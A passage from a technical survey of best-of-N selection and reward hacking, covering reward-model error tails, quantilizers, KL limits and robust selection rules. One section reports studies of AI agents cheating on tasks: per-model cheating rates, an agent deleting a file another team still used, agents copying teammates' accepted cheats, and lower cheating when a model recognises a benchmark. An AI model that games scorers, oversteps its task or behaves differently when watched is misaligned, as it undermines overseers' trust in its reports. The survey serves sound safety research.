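where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget.

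Their theory uses a simple model in which every possible answer has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

As shown earlier for normally distributed scores, a policy K nats from the reference can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). M also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer in the comparisons, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log m).

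They also show how to come close to this limit. If the data include a comparison of every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, the ranking of that set is known, and a policy can gain about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). For large budgets, this is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result.

This revises the earlier picture, in which each reward model had its own fitted peak. Under the new law, the preference data limit how much optimization is worthwhile. The paper recommends a KL budget that grows like log M. Since the KL of best-of-N is about log N − 1, N should grow roughly in proportion to M, or to √M if one relies only on the construction's guaranteed gain. A company that doubles its preference data could perhaps double the number of samples, but the extra gain would be small. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

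The theory explains why gains should stop, but not why the true reward should fall. In the paper's construction, the proxy score of each answer is its expected true reward given the data, so picking answers with higher proxy scores never lowers the expected true reward, however far the optimization goes. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must give high scores to answers for which it has little data, without reducing those scores for uncertainty.

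Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any tested N.

With the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The line in log M fit slightly better than the one in √(log M) when a third of the labels were wrong, but √(log M) had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. The results were similar when the team approximated the tilted distribution instead of using best-of-N, which suggests that the limit comes from the data rather than the optimization method.

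These experiments test how the height of the peak depends on M, but not the recommended rule for the KL budget. They varied M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so adding comparisons on the same prompts might have a different effect. The gold scores were not exactly normal, so the close fit is more impressive, but the reason for it is less certain.

### Error tails

Even with a ceiling on the gain, results can improve steadily, level off or collapse as the number of samples grows. Gui and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors.

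Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus an error with density p. To reach a score of s, a right answer needs an error of s − 1, while a wrong one needs an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

(0.3/0.7) × p(s − 1)/p(s).

A high score s is strong evidence that the answer is right if an error of s is much rarer than an error of s − 1. If the two errors are almost equally common, the score is nearly useless as evidence. The table below shows the share of right answers at three scores.

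| Distribution of errors | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 56% | 48% | 34% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones | 26% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

With normal errors, more samples keep helping, but very slowly, because the highest score grows only like √(log N). Laplace errors have exponential tails, so the probability of an error falls by the same factor with each extra point, and best-of-N improves until it plateaus. Student's t errors have heavy tails, so very large errors are fairly common. Beyond some N, the selected answer usually has a huge error, and the share of right answers falls back to 30%, the same as without selection.

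The result is worse in the last row, where the reward model's errors vary more for wrong answers than for right ones. Wrong answers then make up most of the highest scorers, even though all the errors are normally distributed, and best-of-N can end up doing worse than random selection. This could happen if a reward model scores good letters to landlords consistently but bad ones erratically, giving some of the bad ones very high scores.

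Gui and colleagues prove these results for any bounded true reward. Unbounded rewards create a separate problem for KL penalties. The first three results require the errors to be independent of the true reward. Under that assumption, a decline is impossible if the error density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never curves upward. The normal and Laplace densities are log-concave, but Student's t is not.

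Score and true reward can be strongly correlated even when the scorer's errors have heavy tails. With such errors, true reward eventually falls as N grows, and the correlation affects only where the decline begins and how large it is. For Student's t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and equal shares of right and wrong answers, the best N is 11, whether the scale of the errors is 1 or 3. Simulations with up to 512 samples agreed with the theory. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, true reward fell at all six levels of correlation tested. With 30, it was still rising at 512 samples, because the decline comes much later. In one simulation with unequal variances, performance fell even though the scorer ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

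Testing a scorer with a limited number of samples cannot prove that it is safe with more. Suppose a reward model has a fault that affects one answer in 100,000. At N = 64, fewer than 0.07% of candidate sets contain an affected answer, so the fault has a negligible effect on average quality. At N = 1,000,000, almost every set contains one, and if the fault produces extremely high scores, an affected answer wins.

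### Failures of real reward models

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in practice. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and each of 1,319 grade-school problems. Four open reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

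When the Tulu reward model scored answers without the question as input, the share of correct answers on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4, then fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256. As the theory requires, the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. The top 1% by score were correct 3.1 points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when the input included the question.

The changed format is probably part of the cause, because the missing question alone does not explain the decline. When the team kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, the decline was only 0.8 points and could have been chance. The example shows that a small difference between how developers train a scorer and how they use it can damage the top of the ranking.

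The team also analyzed public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 learned reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the eighth of answers that the reward model ranked highest was at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at N = 2 and then fell 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others lowered correctness from the second sample on, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these was Nemotron-340B, the largest of the models named, so size alone does not prevent reward hacking.

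On this evidence, failures at the top of the ranking are uncommon and concentrated in code, but the data stop at 32 samples and the study does not establish why code is more prone to them. The study also found that an ordinary measure, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, identified the risky cases about as well as a measure based on the top of the ranking. Most failures came from reward models that were visibly poor at the task, rather than from hidden faults in otherwise good ones. In the cases that the researchers flagged in advance, capping N helped, as did selection rules that hedge against high scores.

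Reward hacking can also occur in mathematics when the models are weak. In an informal experiment, Zephyr 1.6B, a small language model that is poor at mathematics, wrote many solutions to problems from the same MATH dataset. Another language model, the judge, was fine-tuned on about 15,000 pairs of solutions to distinguish reasoning that leads to a correct answer from reasoning that does not. It then picked the best of N solutions to new problems. The share of correct answers often rose with N and then fell, although the judge had been trained on solutions of the same kind. This is possibly because a weak model gets few problems right, so there are many more wrong solutions for the judge to overrate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds reward hacking on some datasets and not on others.

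The same faults in a scorer seem to matter for both selection and training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open reward models on MATH-500 with up to 1,024 samples. For each model, it fitted the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues to the proxy score and to actual accuracy, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the accuracy curve. This "degree of overoptimization" varied widely. It was closely related to how well each reward model worked for best-of-64 and for reinforcement learning with PPO, where it accounted for more than 70% of the variation in results.

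The measure does not separate overestimation from decline. A reward model whose scores rise too fast gets a high value even if accuracy never falls, so the study is better evidence that selection and training both depend on the scorer than that both collapse at the same point. Computing the measure for one reward model takes over 500,000 inferences, so Kim and colleagues also looked for tests that need less computation and would predict it. The tests that best predicted the measure were not the ones that best predicted training results.

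## Rare harmful outputs and how far selection can raise them

Best-of-N can return only answers that the reference policy generates. If that policy almost never generates harmful answers, even a scorer that ranks them highest can't make them common.

### A ceiling for any scorer

Let H be any set of answers, such as all letters that threaten the landlord's family, and let p be the probability that one draw from the reference policy is in H.

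1. Best-of-N returns an answer in H only if at least one of the N candidates is in H.
2. Each candidate is outside H with probability 1 − p, so all N are outside it with probability (1 − p)^N.
3. Best-of-N therefore returns an answer in H with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.
4. The chance that at least one of N events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so this ceiling is at most Np.

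The proof holds for any scorer, including a biased, broken or adversarial one. Best-of-N reaches the ceiling if the scorer ranks every answer in H above all others. If the scorer ranks them all last, best-of-N returns an answer in H only when all N candidates are in H, which has probability p^N.

Suppose the model writes a threatening letter once in a million draws, and N = 64. Best-of-64 then returns a threat with probability at most 0.0064%, or about once in 15,600 queries. Over a million queries, the expected number of threats is at most 64, compared with one for single draws. The probability of at least one threat over those queries is 63% with single draws, and at least one is almost certain with best-of-64 and the worst possible scorer. The ceiling therefore limits the expected number of threats on a busy service but doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

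A similar argument applies to the severity of harm. If each answer has a harm score of zero or more, the returned answer's score is at most the sum of all N candidates' scores. That sum is on average N times the expected score of a single draw, so best-of-N multiplies the expected harm score by at most N.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed a selection rule, called a quantilizer, around this kind of limit. *New paper* (2015), a post by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, summarizes the proposal. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from that fraction with the same relative probabilities as before. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10%.

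*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that quantilization makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For any non-negative cost, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. With q = 1/N, this is the same upper bound as for best-of-N.

Lawrence Chan pointed out in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post that Taylor also proved quantilizers optimal, meaning that no policy that stays within this limit for every possible cost has a higher average score. Because the cost could fall entirely on any single answer, the limit prevents a policy from making any answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection. Under that cap, a policy gets the highest average score by making the best answers 1/q times as likely and never giving the rest, as a quantilizer does.

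Best-of-N spreads its probability more gradually. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies an answer's probability, without ties.

| Score quantile | Best-of-64 | Quantilizer with q = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 64 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 |

The quantilizer has a win rate of 99.2% against the reference policy, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64. But using it requires knowing the score at which the top 1/64 begins. A developer could approximate it by drawing 640 letters, ten times as many as best-of-64 needs, and returning one of the ten highest scorers at random. Each threat among the 640 would then have at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the probability of returning a threat would be at most 640p/10, or 64p.

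*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also warns that tightening the selection seems to improve results while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The same is true of raising N, since going from 64 to 128 samples doubles the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer but raises the win rate by only 0.8 percentage points. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

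The limit on harm also fails if hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms. Suppose each letter in the bottom half of the ranking creates $1,000 of goodwill that the scorer ignores, and each letter in the top half destroys $1,000 of it. The hidden effects of the reference policy average zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer loses $1,000 per letter. Carey proves that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the part of the true reward that the score omits has an upper limit. If that part has no limit in either direction, only imitating the reference policy has a guarantee.

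Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated games, each with a faulty score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the true reward in all three games. One of them, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

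### What a KL penalty allows

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning puts no comparable limit on how likely rare outputs can become. In the same comment thread, Chan gave the example of a model that can produce a million and one sentences, all equally likely. A million are ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one is an adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000.

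Filtering for scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the outlier, so the outlier appears about once in 10,000 draws. Best-of-100 returns it about as often. How often it appears in the tilted distribution depends on the penalty coefficient β.

| β | Probability of the outlier | Average score of the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50.8 |
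| 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| 21,700 | 0.01% | 50.04 |

Setting β to 1 favors good ordinary sentences about as strongly as best-of-100 does, but the policy then returns the outlier almost every time. A policy that always returns the outlier is only 13.8 nats from the reference policy, so its penalty at β = 1 is 13.8 points, while its reward rises by nearly 100,000. Making the outlier as rare as it is under filtering requires a penalty so strong that the ordinary sentences hardly improve.

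Chan's example depends on a very large scoring error, which clipping the scores would remove. If the developer caps all scores at 100 and keeps β at 1, the outlier's probability falls to one in 10,000. Best-of-N doesn't need clipping because it uses only the ranks of the scores. Gradient training may also miss the optimum in Chan's example, since it can't reinforce the outlier before sampling it.

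KL distance is a weak limit on rare outputs even without extreme scores. Raising the probability of a set of answers from p to P, and changing nothing else, takes a KL divergence of

P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log( (1 − P)/(1 − p) ).

Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy returns a threat once in a million samples. Another policy with the same divergence could return that threat 27% of the time, but best-of-64 can return it at most 0.0064% of the time, because choosing among 64 samples can raise an output's probability at most 64-fold.

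### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend this point to scores with heavy tails, where the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. A new policy that scores above 1,000 once in 100 answers, instead of once in a million, would raise the average score by about 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference. Another policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, instead of once in a trillion, would also raise the average by about 20 points. Its KL divergence would be only 0.00015 nats, even though it makes those answers ten million times as likely. Best-of-N would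 need at least ten million samples to increase their probability that much.

Such a policy behaves like the reference policy in nearly all its answers. If heavy-tailed scoring errors are the cause and the true reward has a light tail, the policy's average true reward is barely higher than the reference policy's. With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average score. If the errors are also independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's average true reward without limit.

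These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow large, which may still allow real improvement. They also prove that filtering with an ever higher threshold, which is similar to best-of-N, can lose all its benefit when errors have heavy tails, so a limit on harmful outputs doesn't ensure that selection is useful.

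To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the team used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores had heavy tails, while a smaller reward model's scores looked normal.

The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Under this reward model, such hacks add too little reward for a KL-regularized policy to justify the divergence they require.

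This is reassuring about the two models tested, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice. With 16,000 samples, the team had only a 1.6% chance of finding an outlier as rare as Chan's. Searching for extreme scores could find rarer texts, but it can't show that none exist.

### Very large N and very large harms

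The factor-of-N ceiling becomes useless when N is large enough. The ceiling for a one-in-a-million output reaches 50% at about 693,000 samples. Chan noted that reinforcement learning often finds sentences more than 30 nats away from what the base model would write. Finding such sentences by sampling would take best-of-exp(30), or about 10 trillion candidates. Nobody would run this, but Chan's point was that it wouldn't clearly be safe. At that N, the ceiling for a one-in-a-million output is practically 100%.

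Even a low probability may be too high if the damage is large enough. If a letter with a one-in-a-million chance of being produced leads to a loss of $1 billion, the expected loss per query is $1,000 without selection and up to $64,000 with best-of-64. If the possible loss is unlimited, the expected loss may be infinite even for the reference policy, and a guarantee relative to that policy then puts no limit on it. MIRI notes that quantilizers likewise depend strongly on the distribution they start from, and that they do badly in repeated games, where the factor can apply again at every step.

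### How often current models cheat

For some kinds of bad output, p is far above one in a million. The AI safety company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using.

The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal, and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other columns give the ceiling 1 − (1 − p)^N, where each run counts as one candidate.

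| Model | Runs with cheating | Ceiling, N = 4 | Ceiling, N = 16 | Ceiling, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 15% | 49% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 28% | 74% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a few samples, the ceiling gives some protection for the models that cheat least. For other models, or with 64 samples, how often the returned run cheats depends almost entirely on the scorer. The ceiling also applies only to the run that the system returns. If an agent deletes another team's file, the damage is done even if the scorer rejects that run, unless each run has its own isolated copy of the files.

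These figures overstate the ceiling if cheating clusters in a few scenarios. The rates are averages over 25 scenarios. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating came from one scenario where it cheated 20% of the time, the average ceiling for best-of-64 would be 4%.

How close a system comes to the ceiling depends on whether cheating raises the score. The evaluation group METR looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 among unusually high-scoring runs, because successful cheating produces high scores. But METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that many attempts to cheat failed, and best-of-N selection is less likely to pick those.

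A pass/fail scorer gives honest and dishonest passes the same score. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed in 41.5% of runs but passed without cheating in only 26.1%, so 15.4% of runs were dishonest passes. If every task and model matched these averages, best-of-N with random tie-breaking would return a dishonest pass more often as N grew, approaching 37% of the time. With a scorer that always ranked dishonest passes highest, it would return one 93% of the time at N = 16.

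The value of p also varies with the prompt. Kouremetis reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% with strict instructions, although cheating increased in four models. In an informal test, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Best-of-4 selection could raise these rates to at most 81% and 25%, so a rate measured in a test the model can recognize may be a poor guide to deployment.

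Candidates that share a workspace can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated when the shared record of their teammates' work was empty, and 94% did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. A p measured on isolated runs therefore gives the wrong ceiling when later candidates can read earlier ones.

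It is hard to show by testing that p is very small. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, but a measured rate of 0% does not establish that p is zero. If 1,000 independent samples include no harmful output, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%, which still allows a harmful-output rate of up to 17% under best-of-64. Showing at the same confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful output.

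## Selection rules designed to resist reward hacking

A smaller N limits reward hacking and rare harmful outputs, but it makes the system less likely to find a good answer. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to pick among the candidates, and for ways to choose N before deployment.

### Squared error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a selection rule must lose because its scores are wrong. They measure a scorer by its mean squared error on the reference policy's answers,

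ε² = E_{y∼π_ref}[ ( r(x, y) − r*(x, y) )² ],

where r is the proxy reward and r* the true reward. Both lie between 0 and a known maximum, which is 1 in the examples below. A rule's loss is the average true reward of some better policy π* minus the rule's own average.

The loss also depends on coverage, or how often the reference policy already writes the answers that π* favors. They measure it by

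C = E_{y∼π*}[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

so a large C means poor coverage. If one letter in 20 gets the boiler repaired, and π* is the reference policy restricted to those letters, C is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule loses at least ¼√(Cε²) on some problem (for C of at least 16). With C = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.056.

Best-of-N can lose much more. It multiplies an answer's probability by at most N, so the average squared multiplier is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the selected answer's average scoring error is at most √(Nε²). Huang and colleagues prove that there is a problem on which best-of-N loses this much, up to logarithmic factors.

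Suppose most letters have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One in 64 is a threat with a true reward of 0.1, which the model scores just above 0.5. The mean squared error is about 0.4²/64, so its square root, ε, is again 0.05. Best-of-64 returns a threat 63% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.25 below that of an ordinary letter, compared with 0.006 below for a single draw. The example that produces the largest loss depends on N. With this scorer, the loss levels off at 0.4 as N grows.

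Too small an N also loses reward, because the candidates may not include the good answers. With the best choice of N, the guaranteed loss of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all rules is proportional to ε. Cutting ε to an eighth would therefore cut the guaranteed loss to a quarter and the lower bound to an eighth.

### The chi-squared rule

To close this gap, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one on the chi-squared divergence,

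D_χ²( π ‖ π_ref ) = ½ E_{y∼π_ref}[ ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 )² ].

This divergence grows with the average squared multiplier, which determined how much harm scoring errors could do in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by max(0, (r − λ)/β), where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Above the cutoff, the multiplier therefore rises linearly with r, whereas in the tilted distribution it rises exponentially.

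The algorithm, called InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this policy by sampling.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over the candidates.
3. Take N draws in turn and accept each with probability (r − λ)/(1 − λ), or zero if its score is below λ. Return the first one accepted. (The theory uses new draws here, but the experiments reused the old ones.)
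4. If the system accepts none, return one more draw without selection.

To put the scores of the tenant's four letters between 0 and 1, we add 0.6 to each and halve the result, which gives 0.45, 1, 0.2 and 0.75. With β = 0.125, λ is 0.625, and the multipliers are 3 for the best letter, 1 for the second best and 0 for the other two. The target distribution on these four letters therefore gives the second-best letter a probability of 1/4, while best-of-4 never returns it.

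Once N is large enough for a given β, the loss is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β,

however many more candidates the system draws. Setting β = ε/√C matches the lower bound for all rules up to a constant. Developers rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β. Performance can still slip as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it can't fall below it.

The team tested the rule on tasks including GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single draw, when 8,192 candidates are available.

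| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, chi-squared | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The chi-squared rule prevented the damage from OASST, the smallest reward model, but lost some of the benefit of ArmoRM. The comparison favors the chi-squared rule because it used the best β in each case but kept N at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N did about as well.

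Huang and colleagues attribute this to the pass/fail grading. With such grading, the best policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to the reference policy, so its largest multiplier is at most C. They prove that tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal when the largest multiplier is small.

### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block analyze the same selection problem but measure success by win rate against the reference policy, judged by the true ranking. They measure the scorer by its pairwise error ε_pw, which is roughly how often it puts two of the reference policy's answers in the wrong order. A pair tied in the scorer's ranking or the true ranking, but not both, counts as half an error. Doubling all the scores changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the answer that best-of-N picks.

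Their bound on the loss of best-of-N in win rate is a constant times

N ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M( π* ‖ π_ref ), with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

The first term is the loss caused by reward hacking. The second, E_M, is the part of π*'s probability that a policy cannot reproduce when its multipliers are at most M. There is also a proof that no selection rule can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor, provided N is well chosen.

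Too large an N still causes reward hacking. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalize E_M instead of the chi-squared divergence. The optimal policy is then Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they approximate by choosing at random among the N/M highest-scoring candidates (rounding N/M up). The loss is at most a constant times (E_M + M ε_pw + 1/N), so increasing N with M fixed only improves the guarantee.

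They also prove that the chi-squared rule's loss in win rate can exceed the quantilizer's by any factor, even with the best β. Suppose one letter in ten is good, with a score and true reward of 0.01. One in 1,000 is a threat, which scores 1 but has a true reward of 0. The rest have a score and true reward of 0. The scorer's pairwise error is about 0.1%.

| Policy | Win rate | Average true reward |
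|---|---|---|
| Only good letters | 95.0% | 0.0100 |
| Quantilizer, top 10.1% | 94.5% | 0.0099 |
| Best-of-44 (the best N) | 92.4% | 0.0095 |
| Chi-squared rule, best β | 70.0% | 0.0050 |
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 0.0010 |

At the best β, the chi-squared rule favors each threat 100 times as much as a good letter, because the threat's score is 100 times as high. Half of the letters the rule returns are threats.

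The example also shows why the two sets of theorems are compatible. C is 10 and ε² is 0.001, so √(Cε²) is 0.1, while the chi-squared rule's loss in true reward is 0.005. The rule easily meets the guarantee of Huang and colleagues and still has a poor win rate, because good letters win comparisons by a tiny margin in true reward.

Conversely, when best-of-N loses a lot of average reward, the problem involves rare answers with unusually large rewards, which have little effect on win rate. Without ties, an answer that beats 99.9% of the reference policy's answers has a win rate only 0.9 percentage points above one that beats 99%, however much more valuable it is. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about average true reward under any selection rule. If the true reward is pass/fail, average reward and win rate rank policies identically, and tuned best-of-N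 is nearly optimal in both analyses.

Win rate suits a developer whose only evidence of quality is people's comparisons. But it is a poor measure when some mistakes do much more harm than others, because a slightly worse letter and one that gets a tenant evicted both count as losses.

### Choosing N from labeled answers

Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-N and calibrate its N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles, uses the labels to estimate Q(u), the average true reward at quantile u, and solves

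∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The left side is the slope of the expected true reward V(N), with N treated as continuous. In the earlier boiler example, the slope is zero at N = 4.92, which rounds to 5, the best choice. HedgeTune can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-N or the mean of Best-of-Poisson.

HedgeTune relies on V(N) having a single turning point. The earlier counterexample has two, and the slope is also zero near the low point at N = 25, so HedgeTune could return the worst possible N. Developers can avoid this by estimating V(N) for every N they might use and choosing the N with the highest estimate.

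Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on the 60,000 responses whose highest proxy scores they had deliberately corrupted. When they corrupted the top 5% of scores, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at about 50 samples. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. Tuning the temperature avoided the decline in true reward there too, and where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting reproduced the reference policy.

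Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calibrate more than one setting. They weight both the reward model and the reference model's log probability, and they allow negative weights. In one test, they paired a vision-language model answering multiple-choice science questions with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they controlled. With 200 labeled examples, calibration gave the scorer a negative weight when its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing. The negative weight lets a scorer that is usually wrong help rule out answers, whereas HedgeTune would only ignore it.

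A simpler approach is to cap N at the point where the highest-scoring answers start to get worse on labeled data. Gui and colleagues tested this on their 65 combinations of reward model and task. They split each dataset in two, chose a cap on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The cap clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+, the Python benchmark.

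Averaged over all 65 combinations, capping raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. A rank-based version of soft best-of-N raised it by 0.68 points, and the difference is too small to say which method is better. The average gain from capping is small because most combinations needed no cap.

### Choosing N from logged data

HedgeTune needs true rewards for many candidates, but a company may have only a log of the one answer it gave to each prompt and the outcome. For example, a letter-writing service might know whether each tenant's boiler was repaired after the letter it sent. Schweisthal and colleagues use such logs to estimate how well best-of-N would have worked.

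They train a model to predict the true reward and draw a pool of new answers to each logged prompt. The estimate for one prompt is

(predicted reward of the best-of-N winner) + (multiplier) × (observed reward − predicted reward of the logged answer).

The counting method described earlier gives both the first term and the multiplier from the pool. The multiplier is how much more likely best-of-N makes the logged answer. Suppose the prediction model gave a logged letter a 60% chance of success, the landlord did repair the boiler, and best-of-4 makes the letter 2.5 times as likely. The correction is then 2.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 1. Over many prompts, these corrections cancel the prediction model's errors.

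The estimate becomes noisier as N grows. At N = 64, the average squared multiplier is about 32, so if the prediction model didn't improve the estimate, 10,000 logged letters would give about as much precision as 310 direct trials of best-of-64.

Schweisthal and colleagues therefore offer two ways to choose N. One takes the N with the highest estimated reward. The other, Safe Improvement, computes for each candidate N a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single draw, then takes the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it sets N to 1. For example, if best-of-4 has an estimated gain of 6 points with a lower bound of 2, and best-of-16 has an estimated gain of 9 with a lower bound of −1, Safe Improvement picks N = 4.

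With enough logged data, Safe Improvement has a high probability of doing no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee covers average performance on prompts like those in the logs, so selection may still harm some users. The logs may also contain no examples of a rare disaster.

For GSM8K, the team used 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems from three reference models. As N increased, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, so it is not enough to look at the scores.

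### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The methods so far either limit all high-scoring answers or choose one N for everyone. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical answers from the reference policy to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer. At inference, the prediction error α(x, y) serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the system returns the candidate with the highest

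r(x, y) − λ α(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method, called caution, needs prompts and sampled answers to train the predictor, but no true-reward labels.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. The team trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it carries over to new kinds of problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

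| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
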